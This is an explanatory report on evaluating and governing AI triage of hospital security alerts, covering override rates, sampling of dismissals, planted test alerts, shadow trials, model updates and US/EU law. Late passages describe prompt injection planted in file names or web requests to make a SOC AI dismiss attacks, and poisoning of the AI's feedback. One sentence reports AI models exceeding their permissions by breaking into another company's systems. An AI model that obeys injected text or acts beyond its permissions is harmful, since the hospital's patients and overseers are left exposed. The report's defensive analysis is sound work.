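A hospital can train and certify its reviewers and still not know whether they catch the AI's errors on an ordinary shift. SOC software reports how many alerts there were, how fast staff closed them and how often they overrode the AI. All these figures can improve while the SOC misses more attacks.

### Fewer alerts and faster responses

Alberta Health Services runs 106 hospitals and 800 clinics in Canada. VentureBeat reported in June 2025 that it cut false positives by 90% and its average response time to high-priority incidents by more than 30% after adopting an AI-based SIEM from Securonix. This Week Health's *Alberta Health Services Adopts AI-Driven Cyber Defense to Curb Ransomware* (2025) summarised the report that month. The response figure comes from the health system's security chief, Richard Henderson, who compared response times with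 the previous year's. The 90% figure also appears in a Securonix case study.

According to the case study, the 90% is a comparison with the health system's previous SIEM, so it covers everything that changed with the new product, not only the AI. VentureBeat also reports a saving of two to three hours of work a day, which the case study describes as time staff used to spend maintaining the old system.

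Neither account includes the number of attacks that the old and new systems missed. Without that number, another hospital can't tell whether the change made Alberta safer. Dismissing nine in ten alerts at random would also cut false positives by 90%, but it would dismiss 90% of the attack alerts. The average response time leaves out incidents that nobody recognised as high priority. A hospital would also want to know whether response time is measured until an analyst opens the incident or until the attack is contained.

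A large reduction in false positives can conceal missed attacks. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a language model removed 90% of the false positives it examined, but it also left analysts with no alert about 31–44% of the attacks. The simulated network resembled a large technology company's, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital.

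*Carbon Filter* (2024) reports that a system that groups similar commands filtered out 82% of false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of malicious ones. A vendor that advertises a reduction in alerts should be able to supply both figures.

AIDA would look worse than the five approaches it outperformed if they were judged only by analysts' workload. Tsegai and colleagues report that those five sent only 8.5–14.0% of alerts to analysts, less than AIDA did, partly because they dismissed many of the attacks.

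### Override rates

A low override rate can mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking it. In this invented example, two hospitals have the same rate:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong verdicts | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts overridden | 9 | 5 |
| Correct verdicts overridden | 1 | 5 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2 | 100 |

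Review at Hospital A removes most of the errors. At Hospital B, reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct, so review doesn't reduce the total. For clinical AI, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends monitoring override rates together with their clinical outcomes. A SOC can do the equivalent by checking what the overridden alerts turned out to be, along with some of the alerts where the analyst agreed with the AI.

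### Measuring the person and the AI together

Four measures cover most of what a hospital needs to know. All of them require some alerts whose true cause is known.

| Measure | Calculation | Source of known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among dismissed alerts | Attack alerts found ÷ dismissed alerts checked | Fresh investigations of a sample |
| Wrong verdicts caught | Wrong verdicts overridden ÷ wrong verdicts reviewed | Planted test alerts and confirmed incidents |
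| Harmful overrides | Correct verdicts overridden ÷ correct verdicts reviewed | Planted test alerts and follow-up of past overrides |
| Time to a correct decision | Time from the alert to the first correct decision | Incident records and planted test alerts |

The SOC should count harmful overrides that dismiss a real attack separately from those that escalate a harmless alert.

A good AI and a good analyst can still make a disappointing pair. Let a be the share of attack alerts that the AI escalates and h the share of those that the reviewer confirms. Let v be the share of dismissed alerts that somebody reviews, and g the share of attacks they recognise there. The share of attack alerts that the pair catches is

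joint recall = a × h + (1 − a) × v × g

AIDA's recall was 96.9%, and analysts in Bono's trial confirmed 88% of correct malicious verdicts. Together, these figures would make the first term about 85%. Reviewing 5% of the dismissed alerts would add less than 0.1 percentage points, even if reviewers recognised half the attacks in that sample. Most of the misses would come from analysts rejecting correct verdicts, so a better AI would hardly help.

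*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates the same effect with assumed values. Its detection system catches 98.4% of attacks and its analyst recognises 90%. When the analyst reviews only a small share of the alerts, the pair catches 97.1% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. When the analyst reviews every alert, false alarms fall to 0.7% but detection falls to 88.5%. A hospital that quoted only the detection system's 98.4% would overstate its protection.

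**Timing.** If the AI wrongly dismisses an attack alert after 13 seconds and an analyst reopens it three days later, the software may record a closure time of 13 seconds even though the correct decision took three days. Attacks that nobody discovers have no decision time, so any average leaves them out. A better measure is the share of known attacks and planted alerts that staff judged correctly within a set time, such as 30 minutes, with every miss counted as a failure.

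Evaluators can count missed attacks as well as missed alerts, because the two counts can differ. One attack may cause dozens of alerts, and the SOC can still stop it if the AI wrongly closes all but one. An AI can also miss few alerts overall but every alert from a particular attack, as AIDA did when it missed all three alerts from the service scan.

**Measures of detection should allow for the analysts' time.** Canale measures the share of attacks that a system finds before it has produced ten false positives in a day. One set of simple detection rules found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, it found 1%. A hospital whose analyst can read 50 alerts a day should measure what share of attacks would be among those 50.

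### What 300 clean checks prove

The obvious way to look for misses is to reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed alerts. If r is the share of dismissals that are really attacks, the chance that n random checks find none is

(1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose a SOC checks 300 dismissals and finds no attacks. The 95% upper bound on the share of dismissals that are attacks is the share at which 300 checks would have only a 5% chance of finding none. Here it is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer.) If the AI dismisses 10,000 alerts a day, the sample can't rule out about 100 missed attack alerts a day.

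In practice the test is even weaker, because attacks are rare. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a working SOC that gets 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. At a base rate of 0.01%, two to 13 of those would be attacks. If a program dismissed every alert in that SOC, a reviewer who checked 300 of them at random would still have about a 97% chance of finding no attacks.

To show that no more than one dismissed alert in 10,000 is an attack, the SOC would need to check about 30,000 dismissals and find no attacks. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 5,000 hours. This assumes the checkers recognise every attack they see. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to two in 10,000.

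Reviewers find more missed attacks by checking a targeted sample of dismissed alerts than a random sample of the same size. The SOC can concentrate on dismissals where a search returned nothing, a log was disconnected, the alert concerned an administrator account, or patients depend on the system. Suppose five of the day's 10,000 dismissed alerts were real attacks, and four of them were in a high-risk group of 400. Reviewers would find an average of 0.05 attacks by checking 100 dismissals at random, and an average of one by checking 100 from the high-risk group.

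A targeted sample doesn't represent the other dismissals, so the SOC has to scale up the results for each group separately. If 100 checks of the group of 400 find one attack, the best estimate for that group is about four. If 100 checks of the other 9,600 find none, the best estimate there is zero, but the upper bound is still about 280. The SOC should keep some random checks anyway, because they can reveal kinds of error nobody thought to target. *APHRODITE*, a 2006 paper on reducing false positives, describes an earlier alert classifier that regularly sent randomly chosen alerts to an analyst instead of processing them automatically.

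### Planting test alerts

If wrong verdicts rarely occur, sampling can't measure how often reviewers catch them, so the SOC has to plant alerts with wrong verdicts. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of five countries warned that having controls is not enough and that leaders must be confident the controls will work in a real incident, according to Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*. Planted alerts are a fairly cheap way to get evidence of whether human review works.

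A SOC can create a test alert in two ways. It can put a finished alert with a wrong AI verdict into an analyst's queue, which tests only the reviewer. Or it can simulate an attack on a test machine and check whether the logs, the detection rule, the AI and the reviewer all work as intended. The simulation takes more work, but it can reveal a disconnected log, which the first method would miss.

Planting alerts to test human review doesn't require touching a clinical system. The alerts can come from a test server on a separate network, using replayed logs that contain no real patient data. The server should have an ordinary name, because an AI that sees "test" in the name may treat the alert differently. For the same reason, the list of planted alerts should be kept outside the SIEM, where neither the AI nor the analysts can find it.

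A supervisor who has the list of planted alerts has to be on duty throughout the test. If an analyst starts to isolate a machine or call a ward, the supervisor says that the alert is a test and records the analyst's decision. The response software should also block containment for planted alerts, in case the supervisor is slow. The supervisor cancels the test during a real incident or when the SOC is short of staff. Afterwards, someone removes the replayed records so that the AI doesn't learn from them.

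Analysts should know that planted alerts exist but not when to expect them. The AI's verdict should be correct in some of these alerts, or analysts who suspect a test will learn to override it automatically. If managers punish analysts for failing, the analysts will mostly learn to look for signs of a test.

Small samples make the measured catch rate imprecise. If reviewers catch 27 of 30 planted errors, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 98%. At four planted errors a month, reaching 30 takes seven or eight months. Planted alerts also make attacks seem more common than they are, which may keep reviewers more alert. This helps the hospital, but the measured rate then applies only while the planting continues.

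### Running the AI silently first

Before showing analysts any of the AI's verdicts, the hospital can run the AI alongside its existing process and compare the two. This is called a silent trial, or shadow mode. The AI receives live alerts and searches the SIEM, but it can't close alerts or act on any system. It also must not see the analysts' notes, because it could repeat their conclusions.

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 alerts a day runs the trial for eight weeks, and the AI and the analysts disagree on 3% of the 56,000 alerts. Reinvestigating all 1,680 disagreements at ten minutes each would take 280 hours. The hospital should start with the alerts that the AI dismissed and the analysts escalated. If there are 80 of these, a senior analyst can reinvestigate them in about 13 hours, ideally without knowing which verdict came from the AI. The senior analyst should also check a sample of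 the alerts on which the AI and the analysts agreed, since both may have lacked the same log.

There may be very few attacks in eight weeks. If there were ten and the AI caught them all, it could still be missing up to 26% of attacks, by the same arithmetic as before. The trial therefore also needs planted attacks.

The hospital should write down the escalation threshold and the pass marks before the trial starts, so that nobody is tempted to adjust the threshold until the results look good. Canale correctly fixed thresholds on one set of simulated networks before testing them on others. The trial should also include types of attack that nobody used to tune the system. Canale's complete system kept 61% of attacks in its main test, but detected only 17% when the attack types were new to it.

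A silent trial doesn't measure how analysts will react to the AI. The next stage is to show a few experienced analysts the AI's verdicts, including some deliberately wrong ones, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who don't see the verdicts.

### Checking again after a change

A trial result applies to the particular model, instructions and network tested. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several language models on the same 35 alerts. GPT-5 classified 97.1% correctly and GPT-4o-mini 51.4%. Both caught four of the five attacks, but GPT-5 recognised all 30 harmless alerts and GPT-4o-mini only 14. A vendor that switched to a smaller model to save money could quickly fill the queue with false alarms.

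An update meant to improve a model can make it worse. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts, and the model then wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of kinds it had not seen. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, raised this share to between 43% and 86% in six separate runs. A second round of training on the labelled alerts, in place of reinforcement learning, lowered it to 13%.

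The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants hospitals to put changes to an AI's model, prompt, data and software through change control. After a material update, the hospital should compare the new version's performance with both the old version's and the vendor's published results, using data that reflects current conditions. A material decline should halt the deployment. The hospital also needs a saved copy of the old version and criteria for restoring it. For higher-risk systems, the Council recommends another period in shadow mode or a staged rollout.

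It helps to run the old and new versions on the same alerts and read the ones where the verdict changed. If each version misses ten of 200 attacks, but only two of those attacks are missed by both, the miss rate is unchanged even though the new version misses eight attacks that the old one caught.

The hospital should run the same check when its network changes, such as when it installs new patient-record software, replaces its infusion pumps or connects another clinic. Nobody at the AI vendor will know about these changes.

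### Updating the AI from analysts' corrections

The right verdict on an alert can also change while the AI stays the same. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) describe a system that keeps up with such changes by learning from analysts' decisions. They tested it on alerts from a large company's working SOC. In one of their examples, analysts used to escalate alerts about an address but now dismiss them because the firewall blocks it. A hospital should be careful about following that example, because the device that tried to connect could still be infected even if the firewall stopped the connection.

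REFINE stores its triage criteria in a document called a skill, which the AI agent follows. A language model drafts the skill from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them. The agent then applies the skill to those alerts, and the model revises it when the agent's decisions differ from the analysts'. REFINE accepts a final version only if the agent escalates every past alert that the analysts escalated. If no version meets this condition, all the alerts go to people.

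Once the skill is in use, staff check samples of the alerts that the agent closed. A single missed threat or a significant fall in accuracy triggers a new round of revision. The accuracy trigger may be more useful, because the samples will seldom include a rare miss.

Chen and colleagues tested the skills on 150 later alerts in each of four categories. In three categories, the agent still escalated every threat, though one of those contained only five threats, too few to rule out a miss rate as high as 45%. In the fourth, which concerned suspicious programs running on computers, it escalated 80.7% of threats, after escalating every threat in the past alerts.

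For alerts about possible password theft, the agent's accuracy fell from 90.7% on the past alerts to 53.7% on the later ones. Nearly 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared before, such as new security tools and staff applications. The agent correctly dismissed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% from unfamiliar ones. It still caught every threat in this category, so its errors only created extra work for analysts. A hospital that has just installed new software can expect a similar drop in accuracy.

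One of the development runs shows how a reasonable correction can do harm. The first skill escalated nearly everything. A revision made the agent trust software that met four reassuring conditions, which raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but caused it to miss two of the eight threats. REFINE's rule against missed threats kept that version out of use, but a SOC that judged revisions by accuracy alone would have adopted it.

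That rule protects only against misses that the analysts caught. Chen and colleagues use the analysts' everyday decisions as the correct answers, so if an analyst wrongly dismissed an attack, REFINE treats the dismissal as right. In Bono's trial, analysts accepted 46% of the wrong "not malicious" verdicts. If a SOC fed back decisions like those, nearly half of the reviewed errors would return to the AI as confirmed examples of harmless activity. The next version could then dismiss similar attacks with more confidence, and its sampled checks would depend on the same analysts.

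An attacker might also try to corrupt what the AI learns, for example by causing the same suspicious but harmless activity every night until analysts dismiss it by reflex. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the decisions, and they don't study attempts to exploit a skill's blind spots.

A hospital can reduce these risks by recording "closed" and "confirmed harmless" as separate outcomes and letting the AI learn only from confirmed ones, such as a login that the engineer verified by phone. For alerts on clinical systems, a second person should agree before a correction becomes a rule. Each new version of the AI should then pass a test on confirmed attacks that were not used to train it.

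REFINE builds each new skill from the most recent alerts so that outdated decisions don't affect it. In a hospital with only a few real attacks a month, the recent alerts may contain no ransomware. The test set should therefore keep old attacks permanently, and somebody should review the expected answers when the network changes.

Corrections that make the system ignore something need the closest monitoring. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that exclusions added to detection rules to suppress false positives accumulate and persist. An exclusion for a supplier's nightly transfers could still be hiding alerts years after the contract ended, so each exclusion should have an owner and an expiry date.

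## Should AI triage remain a support function?

A hospital that compares its AI's accuracy with its analysts' may find that the AI makes fewer mistakes. It then has to decide whether the AI should keep advising analysts or start making some decisions alone. Rob Hughes, of the security vendor RSA, told HealthTech that people should make the decisions: "AI surfaces the signal; analysts make the call."

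The answer may depend on whether the AI is escalating an alert, dismissing one or isolating a clinical system, because mistakes in these tasks do different amounts of harm.

### Problems that better systems could solve

AI triage misses some attacks, but it may still do better than the people it would replace. Bono's analysts missed about 18% of malicious emails when they worked without AI. Better systems can also reduce the number of attacks that AI misses. With the same model, AIDA missed far fewer attack alerts than the standard designs did.

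It is difficult to prove that an AI can triage alerts safely without human review because a hospital has so few real attacks. An AI may also dismiss the same kind of attack every night at every hospital that uses it, whereas analysts on different shifts have different blind spots, so one may notice what another overlooked.

The AI lacks local knowledge mostly because of gaps in the hospital's records. Rob Demain, who runs the security company e2e-assure, told Infosecurity Magazine that large parts of healthcare networks are invisible to security tools and that "no model predicts what it cannot see". In the imaging archive case, a better model could have detected that the traffic log had stopped, but it could not have determined what the missing records would have contained.

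The hospital can supply some of the local knowledge the AI lacks by collecting more logs and connecting the AI to the maintenance calendar and staff rota. An agent could also message a supplier and wait for the answer. Outside analysts often lack this knowledge too, so this is almost as strong an objection to relying on them as to relying on the AI.

### Problems that would remain

Even with better models, hospitals would need to decide who may put a patient at risk. A future agent might predict how long disconnecting the archive would delay each ward's scans. It would also need access to medical records to know about the two patients who might need surgery that night, and that access would make it a more valuable target for attackers. Clinicians and managers would still have to judge how much delay to treatment is acceptable to protect patient data. This is a good reason to keep people in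 charge of clinical containment, but little reason to stop an AI from escalating alerts.

Attackers can also adapt to whatever the AI dismisses. A criminal may be able to buy the same product and rehearse attacks against it, which nobody can do in the same way against the analyst on shift. If the AI dismisses 3% of the possible versions of an attack, and its verdicts on different versions are independent, a criminal who tries 50 versions has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of finding at least one that it dismisses. If it dismisses only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 5%. Getting past a better model would usually take more attempts, but a persistent attacker can keep trying.

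Some attackers write instructions for the AI itself. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reported that attackers had injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. In a SOC, an attacker could put the prompt in a file name or web request, such as a claim that the IT department has approved the activity. Developers can train models to resist known tricks, but attackers will look for new ones.

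Someone at the hospital has to answer for the model's decisions, however good it is. Hughes argues that accountability must rest with human analysts because security decisions affect patients. But an analyst doesn't have to approve every decision for a human to be accountable. Hospitals already let antivirus software quarantine files automatically, and a manager is responsible for its settings. The same manager could answer for which alerts an AI may dismiss.

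Requiring analysts to sign every verdict may weaken accountability. An analyst with two minutes for each alert can take the blame for a missed attack they had no real chance of finding.

### Attacks that move faster than approval

Sher Baig, the head of the security company Cyber Salus, told the Infosecurity Europe conference in June that manual investigation was failing healthcare and that hospitals should use AI to detect threats early and choose ways to contain them. His company has an interest in hospitals taking that advice.

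The best-known figures on attack speed also come from an interested party, CrowdStrike. It measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminal attacks in 2025, the average was 29 minutes. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that in one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access.

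Human approval can easily take long enough for an intruder to set up another way in. In the imaging archive case, the responder disabled the supplier's account 30 minutes after the suspicious login, but the intruder had already created a second account after 12 minutes.

An average doesn't show how many attacks a quicker response would stop. As a rough guide, suppose that an intruder who has not yet broken out is equally likely to do so in any given minute. With an average of 29 minutes, the share who break out within t minutes is

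1 − e^(−t/29)

| Time from first access to containment | Share of intruders who have already broken out |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 16% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 87% |

On this assumption, a hospital that cut its response time from 20 minutes to five would contain another 34 of every 100 intruders before they spread. Cutting it from five minutes to one would contain another 12, but would probably mean removing human approval. A hospital could therefore get much of the benefit by speeding up approval, for example by letting the on-call responder approve an action from a phone. The times in the table include detection and investigation, so approval itself would have to take only a minute or two.

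Even an AI acting alone would have difficulty stopping the fastest attacks. AIDA took an average of 12.7 seconds per alert, which would leave about 14 seconds to act before a 27-second breakout, provided the alert arrived immediately. CORTEX took a median of 152 seconds. Barriers built in advance, such as separate network zones, are a better defence at that speed.

Many attacks also continue long after breakout. The attackers in Ireland had access for eight weeks before they encrypted anything, and those at SingHealth for about ten months before they copied the patient data. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* cites a 2024 IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. A 20-minute wait for approval adds little to a delay of 204 days, so AI that finds attacks sooner may help hospitals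 more than AI that acts without approval.

### Nights without staff

Covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five full-time people after allowing for holidays and sickness. Hughes says that healthcare has trouble recruiting security analysts and that those who leave take their knowledge of the organisation with them. In November 2026 Geller reported that healthcare security teams were stretched too thin to monitor all the new technology their organisations were adopting. His article draws on a report from DNSFilter, another security company. A count of vacant posts or unstaffed nights would be stronger evidence of a shortage than vendors' opinions.

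When staff are this scarce, the alternative to an AI's decision may be no decision at all. *A Unified Framework* cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. If they had ignored alerts at random, they would have missed about 67% of attack alerts, more than the 40.4% that the simplest agent missed in ALERT-BENCH. Analysts usually read the most serious-looking alerts first, so they probably missed fewer.

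The earlier rule for approving containment also leads to a different decision when nobody is awake to give approval. In that example, a real attack did one unit of harm a minute and wrongly isolating an office laptop did 5 units. If approval takes eight hours instead of 20 minutes, a real attack does 480 units of harm before it is contained. Waiting for approval is then better only if more than 99% of the AI's proposals are wrong (480 ÷ (480 + 5)).

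For a device network, where a wrong isolation does 500 units of harm, waiting until morning is better than letting the AI act alone only if more than 49% of its isolations are wrong. That threshold is too favourable to the AI, because a mistake that nobody corrects until morning would probably do much more than 500 units of harm. The hospital should put a technician and a clinician on call before it considers letting an AI isolate pumps alone.

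### Human error and improving AI

Asking a person to approve the AI's decisions also blocks some correct ones. Bono's analysts rejected 12% of the agent's correct malicious verdicts. If a SOC required their agreement before it quarantined an email, about one in eight of the attacks that the agent caught would get through. Wrongly quarantining an email usually does little harm, so it would make more sense for the agent to quarantine it and for an analyst to release it if necessary. (An urgent referral from another hospital could be an exception.)

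AI is also improving, so current products may do better than the models discussed in earlier sections, many of which date from 2025 or earlier. But an update can make a model miss more attacks, as Canale found.

A more capable agent may also exceed its permissions, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. A hospital should therefore use technical controls to limit what an agent can access, and never rely on written instructions alone.

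### Intermediate arrangements

*A Unified Framework* proposes setting the AI's autonomy for each task based on how complex and critical it is and how far staff can trust the AI with it. The researchers illustrated the idea with an AI assistant in a simulated SOC, so their example can't show what would be safe in a hospital. The three arrangements below apply the same principle, and the benefits and risks given for them are based mostly on reasoning.

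The AI can move suspicious alerts to the front of the queue but must leave the rest open. It can then revisit an old alert when new evidence arrives, such as a second alert about the same account. This prevents the AI from ending an investigation by mistake.

The drawback of keeping AI triage as a support function is that the queue gets no shorter. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts and 144 reviews a day, the hospital would have about 25,700 unread alerts after 30 days. An attack near the bottom of that queue is no easier to find than one the AI dismissed. The arrangement works best for clinical systems, if they produce few enough alerts for people to read them all.

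**Automatic dismissal of narrow alert types.** This can save much more time. About a third of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH were harmless successful logins to a mail server. If a hospital had the same proportion, about 350 of its 1,000 daily alerts would be of this type. At two minutes each, analysts would save nearly 12 hours of work a day by not reading them. But an intruder with a stolen password also logs in successfully, so the hospital needs strict conditions:

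The AI may dismiss an alert about a successful mail login if the computer belongs to the hospital, the user has logged in from it before, and there has been no other alert about the user or the computer in the past seven days. It may not dismiss alerts about administrators or suppliers.

If an auditor checks ten of these dismissals a day and finds no attacks in a month, the AI could still be dismissing three or four attack alerts a day, so the conditions have to provide most of the protection. The audit is more useful for noticing changes, such as a log that no longer records which computer the user logged in from. A single confirmed miss should suspend the rule until somebody can explain the miss.

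The hospital also has to track how many such rules it adds. Each may look safe when a manager approves it, but after two years the AI could be dismissing most alerts under 40 rules that nobody has reviewed together.

**Automatic reversible containment outside clinical systems** would let the AI isolate an office laptop or disable a supplier's account without approval, but it would have to ask before touching anything a ward depends on. Under the assumption used earlier, acting within five minutes of an intruder's first access would contain about 84% of intruders before they spread to other systems. Even when staff are available to approve the action, containment should require stronger evidence than an ordinary escalation.

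Clinical machines aren't always easy to identify. An admissions office laptop might print the wristbands that identify patients, so ward staff should check the list of machines that the AI may isolate. An action is reversible only if somebody is available to reverse it. A hospital with no IT staff at night has the most to gain from automatic isolation but is the least able to undo a mistake. At a minimum, the duty manager needs a number to call at any hour and a contractor who can reconnect the machine.

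Chris Newton-Smith, who runs the compliance software company IO, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI can't compensate for weak governance or overstretched teams. Automatic dismissal and containment both depend on somebody keeping the rules and lists up to date. If a hospital has nobody to do this, it should allow its AI only to escalate alerts.

### American law

The Security Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to assess risks to electronic patient data, regularly review records of system activity, and name an official responsible for security policies. They must also respond to suspected and known security incidents, limit the harm as far as practicable, and document what happened.

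The rule doesn't require a person to approve each verdict on an alert, so a hospital may use AI for some of this work, but it remains responsible for the result. If it can't explain why its AI closed an alert that turned out to be an attack, it will struggle to show that it reviewed its records properly. Having too many alerts is unlikely to be an excuse. "Regulators are not sympathetic to 'We had too many alerts,'" Hughes told HealthTech. HIPAA also imposes duties on contractors that handle patient data for a hospital, such as an outside SOC that reads logs identifying patients.

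HHS proposed a much stricter version of the Security Rule in January 2025. According to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*, it would require an inventory of technology, a network map, a yearly penetration test and a vulnerability scan every six months. MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections* also lists network segmentation and stronger planning for security incidents. These measures would help a SOC isolate the right machine, but they don't determine whether a person or an AI should triage alerts.

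The proposal may never become law in its current form. TechTarget's *OCR director defends HIPAA updates* reports that more than 100 hospital systems, provider organisations and industry associations asked HHS to withdraw it in December 2025. In March 2026 the director of the responsible HHS office had not decided which parts, if any, to adopt. In its autumn 2026 agenda, HHS forecasts final action in July 2027, according to National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026). National Law Review's *Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* (2026) explains that the changes HHS finalised to the separate HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026 leave the Security Rule unchanged.

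### European law

The EU's NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for essential services, including most medium-sized and large hospitals, and each member state puts it into effect through its own law. Article 20 requires a hospital's managers to approve its security measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take cybersecurity training. National law must make it possible to hold managers liable if the hospital breaches its cybersecurity duties. The board therefore shouldn't let a vendor's default settings determine which alerts an AI may dismiss.

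Article 23 sets deadlines for reporting a significant incident, such as one that severely disrupts services. The hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

Suppose an AI correctly flags a significant incident as malicious at ten on Friday night, and nobody reads the verdict until Monday morning. The directive doesn't specify whether an AI's verdict means the hospital is aware of the incident. If it does, the early warning was due by ten on Saturday night. A cautious hospital would make sure serious escalations reach somebody at weekends.

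The EU's AI Act imposes further duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain that Article 26 requires hospitals using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hospitals must also monitor the systems and keep logs. A separate tool that triages a hospital's security alerts is probably not high-risk, so these duties would not apply.

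A system can be high-risk because of its use, if that use is listed in Annex III, or because it is part of a regulated product. The Annex III entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not healthcare. Recital 55 adds that components used only for cybersecurity should not count as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*).

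The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) confirm this reading and give the detection of unauthorised access as an example. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives an even closer example, an AI that monitors an energy grid's networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The Commission does not treat it as high-risk, even though electricity supply is on the list.

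Other entries in Annex III could still apply. One covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers, so a hospital that used user behaviour analytics profiles to judge staff performance could bring the tool into the high-risk category. The word "triage" can also cause confusion, since Dennstädt and colleagues list AI that triages patients as high-risk.

The product rules apply to AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product also requires an outside conformity assessment. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that AI can count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health. Open Legal Blog Archive's *high risk ai system guidance published* (2026) notes that this could include AI used for cybersecurity. An AI that a manufacturer built into an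 infusion pump to detect attacks and cut the pump's connection might be high-risk, but a separate tool that reads the hospital's logs probably would not be.

Keeping the AI in a support role doesn't affect its classification. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement can't change a system's purpose and so can't remove its high-risk status. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and the final version may differ. The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

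Much of the advice in earlier sections goes further than these laws do:

| Practice | Status |
|---|---|
| Review system activity, respond to security incidents and document them | Legal duty in the US under the HIPAA Security Rule |
| Have management approve and oversee security measures, and report significant incidents on time | Legal duty in the EU for hospitals that NIS2 covers |
| Support AI literacy among people who use AI for the hospital | Legal duty in the EU under Article 4 of the AI Act |
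| Assign competent people with authority to oversee the AI | Legal duty under Article 26 of the AI Act, for high-risk systems only |
| Have a person approve an agent's consequential actions | Voluntary guidance from the US Health Sector Coordinating Council |
| Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Guidance from six government agencies in five countries |
| Read the alert before the AI's verdict, audit dismissals and plant test alerts | Good practice, supported mostly by research outside hospital security |
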